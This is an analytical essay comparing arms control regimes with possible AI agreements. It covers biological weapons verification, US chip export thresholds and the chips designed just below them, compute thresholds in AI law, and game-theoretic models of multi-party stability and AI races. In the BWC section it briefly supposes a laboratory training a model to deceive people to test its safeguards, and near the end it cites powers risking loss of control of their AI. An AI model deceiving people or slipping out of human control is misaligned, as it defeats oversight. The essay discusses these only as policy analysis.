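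### A Soviet weapons programme with a civilian cover

From the mid-1970s, as the convention was coming into force, the Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons organisation called Biopreparat. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts its cover story, which was that it did civilian work. A factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan stood ready to make tons of anthrax if ordered. This violated Article I on any reading, because no vaccine programme needs tons of anthrax. But the purpose rule made the cover story plausible, because a civilian institute could have good reasons to work with dangerous germs.

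Outsiders got a strong clue in 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat. American analysts went back over satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. According to the National Security Archive, they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military compound, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. This evidence pointed to an accident at the facility, but an accident at a defensive laboratory might have left much the same signs.

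Evidence of purpose came from an insider. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, about five weeks later but did not raise the subject. The American and British ambassadors delivered a private protest in May 1990.

Soviet documents that Hoffman obtained show ministers discussing how to keep up the concealment. In January the defence minister objected to exchanging any information with the Americans because it would contradict years of Soviet denials. In August the foreign minister was still telling his American counterpart that the country had no biological weapons. British and American experts first visited the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. A second senior official, Biopreparat's deputy director Ken Alibek,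 defected in 1992, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013).

Western governments therefore did not get an inside account of the programme until about ten years after the Sverdlovsk outbreak. By then the programme was about fifteen years old, and it was far too late to respond usefully.

### Three American projects

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects, which the US government said were defensive. The table gives the main arguments about each, drawing on Enemark's legal analysis and Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (2001). The Acronym Institute identifies the agencies involved.

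| Project | What it involved | For its legality | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision (CIA), 1997–2000 | Building and testing a copy of a Soviet bomblet with harmless stand-in germs | The CIA feared that such bomblets were for sale, and its copy had no fuse | Article I has no defensive exception for delivery devices |
| Bacchus (Defense Threat Reduction Agency), 1999–2000 | Building a small germ factory from commercial parts and making two pounds of harmless bacteria | It tested whether terrorists could do the same without being noticed | The plant could have made real anthrax |
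| Jefferson (Defense Intelligence Agency), 2001 | Recreating a Russian anthrax strain that resisted a vaccine | The plan was for a gram or less, to test the American vaccine | A strain that defeats a vaccine may have no peaceful use in any quantity |

Enemark considers Jefferson the easiest to defend. The Pentagon said it had not yet made the strain and would wait for legal reviews. He thinks Clear Vision probably broke the convention. Under Article I, a peaceful purpose can justify having a germ, but the article's second paragraph bans any weapon or equipment "designed" to spread germs for hostile purposes. He compares the bomblet to a rifle, which is designed to fire bullets even if its owner only wants to stir paint with it.

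James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, supports this reading. He argued that if defence could excuse delivery devices, a country could build every component of a weapon and call the work defensive. But some government lawyers had approved the tests on the condition that nobody intended to use the bomblet offensively. American law may have encouraged them because, unlike the convention, it makes an exception for delivery systems with peaceful purposes.

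Few governments complained publicly. A European official told Brugger that the projects would make it easier for other countries to pass off their own work as biodefence, and that Washington would have been the first to object if it had found such work elsewhere. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the disclosure, and allies later said privately that sympathy had kept them from showing their anger. Leonard doubted that the projects would have had much effect anyway, saying that marginal violations rarely become big issues unless some party takes them up for other reasons.

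Better inspection could have helped with the Soviet programme, because outsiders lacked the facts and the law was clear once they had them. Outsiders soon knew roughly what had happened with the American bomblet but still disagreed about whether it was legal, so better inspection would not have settled that argument.

### Why the inspection protocol failed

Less than six weeks before the disclosures, the United States had rejected a plan for inspections. Members had been negotiating a protocol since 1995 that combined declarations of relevant sites, visits to some of them and investigations of suspected breaches. On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that his government could not support the draft, even with changes.

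The negotiators had taken the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) argues that this model would not work for biology. A limited number of plants make the immediate ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment because the chemicals are so toxic and corrosive. Members can declare all of these plants, inspectors can visit them regularly, and finding an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands.

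To illustrate his objection with invented numbers, suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 500 of them and receives visits to 50 of those each year. If the declared sites and the visited sites were both chosen at random each year, a secret weapons laboratory would have a 0.5 percent chance of a visit each year, and about a 5 percent chance over ten years. A visit might still find nothing. Mahley added that most visits would go to countries unlikely to be cheating, where they could expose trade secrets and details of biodefence work.

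But the calculation leaves out investigations of particular suspects. The experts who went to Soviet sites in 1991 already had a defector's account, and what they saw strengthened their case. Supporters of the protocol also wanted to make governments less sure that they could hide a weapons programme, which doesn't require inspectors to find every weapon. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, by the specialists Pearson, Dando and Sims, called the American decision "a huge mistake".

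An official quoted in Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* said the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol. Most of the other countries were unwilling to continue without the United States. The delegations could not agree on a final report because they disagreed about whether to blame Washington.

The timing raises the suspicion that Washington wanted to protect its secret projects. The Pentagon denied any connection, but its spokeswoman also said the protocol would have made biodefence very hard. Mahley had already given biodefence as a reason too, so the general concern was public.

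The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and its members have destroyed entire declared stockpiles, but it has still had disputes. In November 2026, Britain's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero) accused Russia of poisoning people with nerve agents and using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops. Police may lawfully use riot control agents on a crowd, but soldiers may not use them in battle, so this part of the chemical ban also depends on purpose. That purpose is easier to judge than a laboratory's because investigators can establish where the gas was used and against whom.

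### Where the working group stands in 2026

For two decades after 2001, members made little progress on verification. In 2022 they created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus, so any of the 189 members can block the result. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that most delegations broadly support the draft, while Russia and Iran have objected. In August the United States questioned wording on whether verification should be "legally-binding".

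CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by the end of that month delegations had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, including almost all of the part on verification. The agreed parts do not bind anyone unless the group adopts the whole report. Even if it does, the convention will not yet have inspectors, because the verification text only describes what future discussions might cover.

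The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

In September 2025 President Trump proposed an AI system to verify the convention, and Russia called the proposal "brilliant" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that such a system could help members compare information but could not create a verification regime they had not agreed to. Software might flag an unusual order for fermenters, for instance, but members would still have to decide what counts as defence.

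### Is zero easier to keep?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies at war may find it easier to use no gas than to use only a little. If they allow some gas, they have to settle how much, where and against whom, and they may have no way to negotiate. No gas is an obvious limit that needs no discussion, and each side can tell when the other has broken it.

Scharre and Lamberth's comparison of past agreements mostly supports him. Complete bans on exploding bullets and blinding lasers have largely held, while rules that allowed submarines and bombers to attack some targets but not others collapsed in wartime. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) describes how Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers went off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint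 soon ended. That accident could not have happened if neither country had been allowed bombers.

They think simplicity helps, but that a weapon's military value matters most, and that states weigh this value against how horrible the weapon seems. Most of the bans that lasted covered weapons that were not especially useful, so those bans might have survived with more complicated wording. It also helps if states can comply and can check on one another, and if only a few parties have to agree. The US–Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules, but only two parties had to accept them, and the rules applied in peacetime. The treaties on land mines and cluster munitions look simpler than they are because they put their exceptions into the definitions.

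Scharre and Lamberth count the biological weapons ban as a success, even though some countries violated it. CBW Events also credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many had feared. But Downs and colleagues' point about easy promises applies here too. If most governments never wanted these weapons, their compliance is little evidence that the ban is strong. Even a complete ban did not stop the Soviet Union, which did want them.

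Schelling was writing about the use of gas in war, which the other side can see. The BWC also bans development, which happens in laboratories and is harder to see. Its total ban avoided the disputes over quantity that troubled the naval and nuclear treaties, since nobody had to negotiate a ratio of anthrax stocks or estimate whether a rival was 10 percent over its limit. But members still had to judge what a programme was for, and Clear Vision shows how far officials in one government can disagree about that.

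Even a complete ban on AI would be hard to word. CNAS observes that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI, and compares it to a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". A pause on frontier AI would be narrower, but if it allowed safety research and forbade research to make models more capable, someone would have to judge purpose, as under the BWC. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. A laboratory might also train a model to deceive people to test whether its safeguards catch the deception, much as Project Jefferson was meant to test a vaccine. A cap on training compute avoids some of these judgements by going back to a proxy, although the draft AI treaty discussed later would also restrict some research.

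## US chip export thresholds: products designed to sit just below a rule

The best-documented numerical limit in AI so far applies to computer chips. Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to sell the most powerful American AI chips to China, and until 2026 officials reviewed most applications on the presumption that they would refuse. The US imposed the limit without a treaty or China's agreement, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that introduced it, calls it "unilateral". The Bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, sets the thresholds, and sellers such as Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, must obey them.

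The record is therefore weak evidence of how rival states would treat one another, but good evidence of what happens when engineers know exactly where a limit is. The Bureau publishes its thresholds and chip makers usually advertise how fast their products are, so it is easier to check a chip against the limit than it was to check a treaty cruiser, whose weight naval attachés had to guess.

### A chip with one number lowered

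The first rule covered a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the rule denied China chips that were both fast and easy to combine.

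Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds. By November 2022 the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia said in a statement carried by The Express Tribune that the new chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that the other main specifications were virtually unchanged. The A800 therefore kept the A100's processing power and avoided the rule because it transferred data more slowly.

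The reduced transfer speed might slow a buyer's training only a little. Suppose a training run spends 80 percent of its time calculating and 20 percent waiting for data to move between chips. At two thirds of the old transfer speed, the waiting takes 1.5 times as long, so the whole run takes 10 percent longer. In 2023 Nvidia also reduced the transfer speed of its next chip, the H100, for China. According to TechPowerUp, the Chinese version, the H800, had half the transfer speed of one H100 model, which would make the same run take 20 percent longer. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

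Both chips are clear cases of marginal compliance. They were lawful, and the Bureau later acknowledged that chips outside its first rule could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

### The density test of October 2023

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its first rule after just over a year. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the new version dropped transfer speed, the criterion Nvidia had designed around. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence for any chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more, however slowly it exchanged data.

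That alone would have left another gap, because a buyer could have replaced one chip scoring 6,000 with three scoring 2,000. The Bureau therefore added a test of performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a score of at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. A chip that scores 2,000 on 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so it would need a licence. To get below 5.92, its maker would have to spread the same performance over more silicon, which makes each chip more expensive.

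The Bureau also added a requirement for data-centre chips just below the threshold. Exporters could sell these chips to China without a full licence, but they had to notify the Bureau first and give it 25 days to review the sale. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes this as a "gray zone" for chips that met the new limits but went against the purpose of the rule. The review gave officials a chance to spot new workarounds before the chips shipped.

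Nvidia told investors that the A800 and H800 now needed licences, along with the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. A wider rule catches more products that are harmless. This rule also cost Nvidia sales. China had once provided up to a quarter of the company's data-centre revenue, but Fortune (2024) reported that its share had fallen to a "mid-single-digit percentage" by early 2024.

### The H20 and the missing limit on memory

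Nvidia's finance chief said in February 2024 that the company was already shipping new chips that needed no licence, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. The best known was the H20, whose reported speed of 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second gives it a processing score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which it would have entered the notification band. Chips scoring between 1,600 and 2,400 also entered the band if their density was 3.2 or more, but the H20's was about 2.9.

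Nvidia cut the H20's capabilities far more than the A800's. The H20's score is about 15 percent of the H100's, which makes it a poor chip for training large models. But Nvidia kept its fast memory and fast links to other chips, since the 2023 thresholds covered neither. These features help most in running a trained model, because the chip then spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory.

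In December 2024 the Bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast type that AI chips use, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. The H20 stayed legal until April 2025, when the government required a licence for it too. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The US government cleared the H20 for China again in the middle of the year, but by then the Chinese government was telling companies not to buy it.

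### Drawing the line around existing chips

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025) calls the H200 almost six times as powerful as the H20, though the ratio is closer to seven by the Bureau's processing score. For a few weeks, the old restrictions still applied, at least in theory, to the weaker A100 and H100.

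The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) removed this oddity in January. Officials would now consider applications case by case for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post on a data-centre company's blog, calculates a score of 15,832 for Nvidia's H200 and 20,800 for AMD's MI325X, or 99 percent of the limit. This time, though, the Bureau set the limit to fit the chip, since the rule names both products as examples.

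The new policy also made it harder to design a chip for the threshold, because it applied only to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. A company could not develop a new chip with a score of 20,999 for the Chinese market. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment. A seller could export to China at most half as many units of a product as were sold for use in the United States, and had to certify that these exports would not delay American orders. Chinese buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

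Hardly any H200s had reached China by mid-2026. The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reported in February that Nvidia had permission to export a small number but had earned nothing from them. By May the US government had approved ten Chinese buyers, but none had received a delivery, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000.

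By then, China's limits on these chips were tighter than the US limits, because Beijing wanted companies to use domestic processors. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family to Chinese customers in the quarter ending in October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Chinese companies had meanwhile ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with US export rules.

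### Renting what a company cannot buy

A Chinese company could also avoid the chip thresholds by renting computing power abroad. The October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether that covered a Malaysian data centre that kept the chips and sold time on them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, in part to serve Chinese customers. This form of circumvention sacrificed less performance than using any redesigned chip, because the customer could use the best hardware at full speed.

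The Bureau released a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know a data centre will give a Chinese-owned company access to chips with a combined processing score above 12 million. Data centres that share computing work count as one, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large job between two linked sites. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s or H200s. Running at 40 percent of their top speed for a year, those chips could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, which is probably enough to train a capable model but not a frontier one.

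The table compares how long the government took to respond to each workaround, counting from the rule that the workaround avoided.

| Rule | Workaround | What it kept | Government's response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: processing score and transfer speed | A800 and H800 | Processing power | New thresholds, October 2023 | 12 months |
| October 2023: processing score and density | H20 | Fast memory and links | Licence requirement, April 2025 | 18 months |
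| October 2023: exports for Chinese-owned companies | Renting chips abroad | Full use of the best chips | Remote access rule, November 2026 | 37 months |

Nvidia was much faster, with a substitute ready about one month after the first rule and new ones shipping four months after the second. Chinese customers could buy a chip designed to avoid the current rule for about 25 of the 30 months from October 2022 to April 2025. But the thresholds still limited what they could buy, because the H20 was much weaker than the chips it replaced. If the government lowers a limit far enough, the chips sold will be less capable even when sellers design right up to it.

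### Do developers stop just below the compute thresholds?

Several laws set thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. If developers responded to these thresholds as chip makers did to export limits, an unusual number of models would be trained with just under 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

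AI developers have less reason than chipmakers to stay just below a threshold. Chipmakers usually couldn't sell a chip above the export threshold in China, while a model above a compute threshold is still legal but brings extra duties. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40 percent of its top speed, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million. A company that can spend $140 million on one training run probably won't accept a weaker model to avoid publishing a safety plan. A smaller developer near the European threshold might, especially if it has few customers in Europe.

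Many developers have crossed the lower threshold, which the EU set at 10^25 FLOP. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times that amount, to train the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold. These figures suggest that the threshold doesn't stop developers in general, but many of the models came out before the EU duties began in August 2025. The figures also don't show whether other developers are clustering below the threshold.

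A test for bunching would compare the number of models just below the line with the number just above it, before and after the law took effect. But many developers no longer publish their compute, so researchers have to estimate it. Suppose their estimates are accurate to within a factor of two, the accuracy US officials once claimed for seismic readings of Soviet tests. A model trained with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP would then have about a 38 percent chance of appearing to be above the threshold, and errors of that size could easily hide a real cluster just below it.

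Even an accurate count would leave developers' motives uncertain. DeepSeek's V3 used roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold, but the company's limited access to chips and efficient training methods could also explain that. The public evidence does not settle whether developers are deliberately staying below the legal thresholds.

### Revising a treaty, and the cost of revising too often

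The United States could change its chip thresholds in about a year because it needed nobody else's consent. Changing a treaty normally requires the agreement of its members, including those that benefit from the loophole. The naval powers took eight years to close their loophole for small aircraft carriers. At Nvidia's pace, that would be enough time for several generations of chips designed to get around a rule.

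The parties could instead agree in advance on who may change the limit. In the EU, the European Commission can adjust the compute threshold without a new law, although the European Parliament and national governments can object. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for chemicals the treaty already controls, and the change binds every member. States may be more reluctant to give others that power over frontier AI, because a new threshold could hurt one country's industry much more than another's. They would give up less under a notification band like the Bureau's, in which members would declare projects just below the limit. The others would then have at least some time to discuss a workaround before it was in use.

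Frequent revision disrupts the plans that companies and governments make around rules they expect to last. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* said in 2023 that companies should expect updates at least once a year. Some rules did not last a year. The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, came out in January 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the Bureau dropped enforcement before companies had to comply that May. Another rule extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on US blacklists. Swanson's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) reports that the government suspended it after about six weeks, following trade talks with China.

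The remote access rule went further by reinterpreting an earlier rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. The Bureau now says that the October 2023 rule already prohibited renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Companies that relied on the earlier advice have reason to wonder whether compliance will protect them in future.

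Giving companies more notice of a rule would help them plan, but it would also help buyers prepare. When companies asked for longer delays, the Bureau answered that six months' notice of the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. The United States had used a similar delay to test large warheads before the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests took effect.

Suppose a chip designed for a threshold costs as much to develop as it earns in 12 months. The seller makes a profit if the government moves the threshold after 18 months, but loses half its investment if the change comes after six. Frequent revision can therefore discourage companies from designing products just below the line. Nvidia's charge on the H20 shows how expensive a sudden change can be. But Nvidia remains under American law even when compliance is unprofitable, whereas a state that keeps losing what it invested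 under a treaty's old limits can leave the treaty.

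## How the number of parties changes stability

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each had one main rival to watch. An agreement on frontier AI might have more members, which can make it less stable in at least four ways. Simple models show how large each effect could be, but they rest on assumptions that may not hold for AI.

### The temptation to take everything once

Economists worked out the first effect for cartels. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, describes a model in which *n* firms sell the same product, keep its price high without a formal agreement, and share the profit equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one period, but the others then cut their prices too, and no firm makes a profit again.

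Whether cheating pays depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. If the total profit is 1 per period, a loyal firm earns 1/*n* every period, which is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − δ) altogether. A cheat earns 1 once. Cooperation therefore holds only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The minimum is 0.5 for two parties, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten.

A period here is the time a cheat can enjoy its gain before the others respond. If that were one year, most governments could meet these figures. But suppose a breach takes five years to come to light. A government that values next year at 95 percent of this one would then have a discount factor per period of 0.95^5, or about 0.77, which is enough for an agreement among four parties but not among five.

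Unequal shares make the problem worse, because the party with the smallest share has the most to gain. A party with a share *s* needs a discount factor of at least 1 − *s*. Italy had about 10 percent of the capital-ship tonnage that the Washington Treaty divided among five navies, so in this model it would have needed a discount factor of about 0.9, compared with 0.8 if the shares had been equal.

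The number of parties matters in the cartel only because a defector takes everyone else's share. If each member instead gained 1 per period from an agreement and a defector gained 2 once, regardless of the number of members, complying would be worth 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. This is at least 2 whenever δ is at least 0.5, so the minimum δ would be the same for any number of parties.

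AI probably falls between these cases. Members don't divide the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe the way firms divide a profit, so a new member doesn't reduce the benefit to the others. A lead over nine rivals might be worth more than a lead over one, but probably not nine times as much.

Laboratory evidence supports the conclusion better than the reasoning behind it. *An Experimental Test of Tradeoffs between Discount Rates and Number of Firms* reports that prices fell as markets grew from two firms to four, but making the future less valuable had no further effect. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, also found that tacit collusion was easier for two firms. Tacit collusion is only a rough guide to treaties, because diplomats can talk to each other.

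In the standard theory, a discount factor just above the minimum sustains cooperation as well as one far above it. Bruttel's *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?* presents experimental evidence that the distance above the minimum matters too. If so, new members could weaken an agreement well before they raised the minimum above the parties' discount factor.

### More reviews, more false alarms

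Suppose inspectors review every party once a year, and each compliant party has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance that a yearly review of *n* compliant parties produces no false alarm is 0.95^*n*, which is 90 percent for two parties, 77 percent for five and 60 percent for ten. The average wait for the first false alarm would be about ten years with two parties and about two and a half years with ten.

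Ten parties could get back to a 90 percent chance of no false alarms if inspectors cut the false-alarm rate for each member to about 1 percent. But inspectors would need stronger evidence to raise an alarm, so they would miss more violations. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, a violation three standard errors above the limit would set off the original alarm 91 percent of the time and the stricter one only 75 percent.

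Cartels can collapse this way. A later version of the cartel study, *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2007), explains that firms that cannot see one another's prices have to infer cheating from their own results, so a random fall in demand can start a price war. Governments have often been more patient. The United States, for example, accused Moscow of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit but kept observing it. In a larger agreement, though, an accused party has to satisfy several governments, and the least patient of them may act alone.

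### Chain reactions

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker, began writing equations for arms races while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, describes three terms in them. A state adds arms in response to its rival's arms, at a rate *k*. It cuts back in proportion to its own arms, at a rate *a*, because they are expensive. It also has a constant grievance, *g*, that makes it arm even when nobody threatens it. For a state with arms *x* and a rival with arms *y*,

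rate of change of *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*.

Suppose *n* identical states each react to all the others. When they all have arms *x*, each one's arms change at the rate (*n* − 1)*kx* − *ax* + *g*. Arms settle at a steady level only if *a* is greater than (*n* − 1)*k*. Otherwise the race accelerates without end. The table uses *a* = 1, *k* = 0.3 and *g* = 1.

| States | Combined reaction, (*n* − 1)*k* | Level at which arms settle |
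|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 5 | 1.2 | They never settle |

Any two of the five states would be stable on their own, but the five together are not. Smith notes that the same can happen with three states.

If everyone obeys the treaty, the race would stop at the legal limit. In this model, a fifth party would push everyone up to that limit without breaking the treaty, which is harmless only if the safety margin is wide.

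The result assumes that a state reacts as strongly to its fourth rival as to its first. Before the First World War, Britain aimed for a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined, so another small navy would not have changed its target. If states react to the average of their rivals' arms, the race settles whenever *a* exceeds *k*, however many states there are. Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Smith finds little statistical evidence that military spending follows stable equations of this kind.

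Extra states can also calm a race. *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race* (Šiljak, 1976) shows that if allies stop reacting to one another and nothing else changes, alliances cannot destabilise a stable race and can even stabilise an unstable one. In its five-state example, an alliance of three would cut the combined reaction from 1.2 to 0.9, and the race would settle. But Šiljak concedes that states outside an alliance might react to it more strongly. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) allows for peacekeepers, which reduce the hostility between other states. Many of its simulations never settled.

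### Matching the boldest

Some parties will want to go closer to the line than others. Let 0 be the most cautious position and 1 the line, and suppose each party's preferred position is independent of the others' and equally likely to be anywhere in between. The chance that all *n* positions are below *x* is *x*^*n*, so the highest position averages *n*/(*n* + 1). If everyone moves up to match the boldest party, they end up on average at 0.67 with two parties, 0.83 with five and 0.91 with ten.

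The first few parties account for most of the increase in the average. A third party raises it from 0.67 to 0.75, while an eleventh raises it by less than 0.01.

The interwar navies come closest to this pattern, because a navy with smaller cruisers might have had to fight full-sized ones. But a government may not need to match a bold party that is weak or far away. If parties matched the average position instead of the highest, they would end up averaging 0.5, no matter how many there were.

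### What extra teams do to an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens without any agreement. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

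A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest version, teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε gains an extra ε/μ chance of winning, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team has a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Extra teams raise the risk because each one is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by lowering its safety.

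The table gives the risk of disaster from their formulas when *e* is 1 and μ is 4.

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Only its own | 8% | 33% | 64% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 65% |

Information about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes less care over safety to make up for it. When all the capabilities are public, the leading team decides how much care to take based on its lead over the runner-up, and it takes the greatest risks when the two are close. The top two are usually closer together when there are more teams.

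Both effects can reverse. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk falls from 2.1 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, but rises to 3.8 percent with ten. When enmity and the importance of skill are both low, making capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

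A treaty can still include inspections. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and that an agreement could let teams stop racing altogether. But the result suggests that inspectors should confirm that a party is under its limit without revealing how close it is to the leader.

In this model, only the winner can cause a disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes several powers that each accept a double-digit risk of losing control of their AI because they think falling behind would be worse. If each power independently had a 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be 19 percent with two powers and 41 percent with five.

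### Who will punish a member that leaves?

Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane's essay *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (2011), first published in 1985, attributes much of the success or failure of cooperation between states to three factors: how far their interests overlap, how much the future matters to them, and how many of them there are. Numbers matter partly because punishing a defector burdens the state that does it, and each member of a large group can leave the job to the others. When there are only two states, the injured one has to respond itself.

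Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, finds the further problem that members may be better off not punishing at all. In his model, one country's restraint benefits every country, including those that don't join. Suppose each country's restraint costs it 1 and gives every country a benefit of 0.3. If four countries all hold back, each gains 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2. If one then left, the other three would each lose 0.1 by carrying on, so they would quit too. Because all four know this, none leaves.

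With five countries, full restraint is worth 0.5 to each. If one leaves, it gets 1.2 instead. The remaining four still gain 0.2 each by continuing to show restraint, so their threat to quit is not credible.

The maximum number of members depends on how much one country's restraint benefits each country. If that benefit were 0.05, up to 21 countries could stay in an agreement, but their combined gain would be only about 1. If it were 0.3, the same 21 countries could gain 111 in total, but no more than four would stay in. Barrett concludes that a treaty covering nearly every country can be self-enforcing only when there is little to gain from it.

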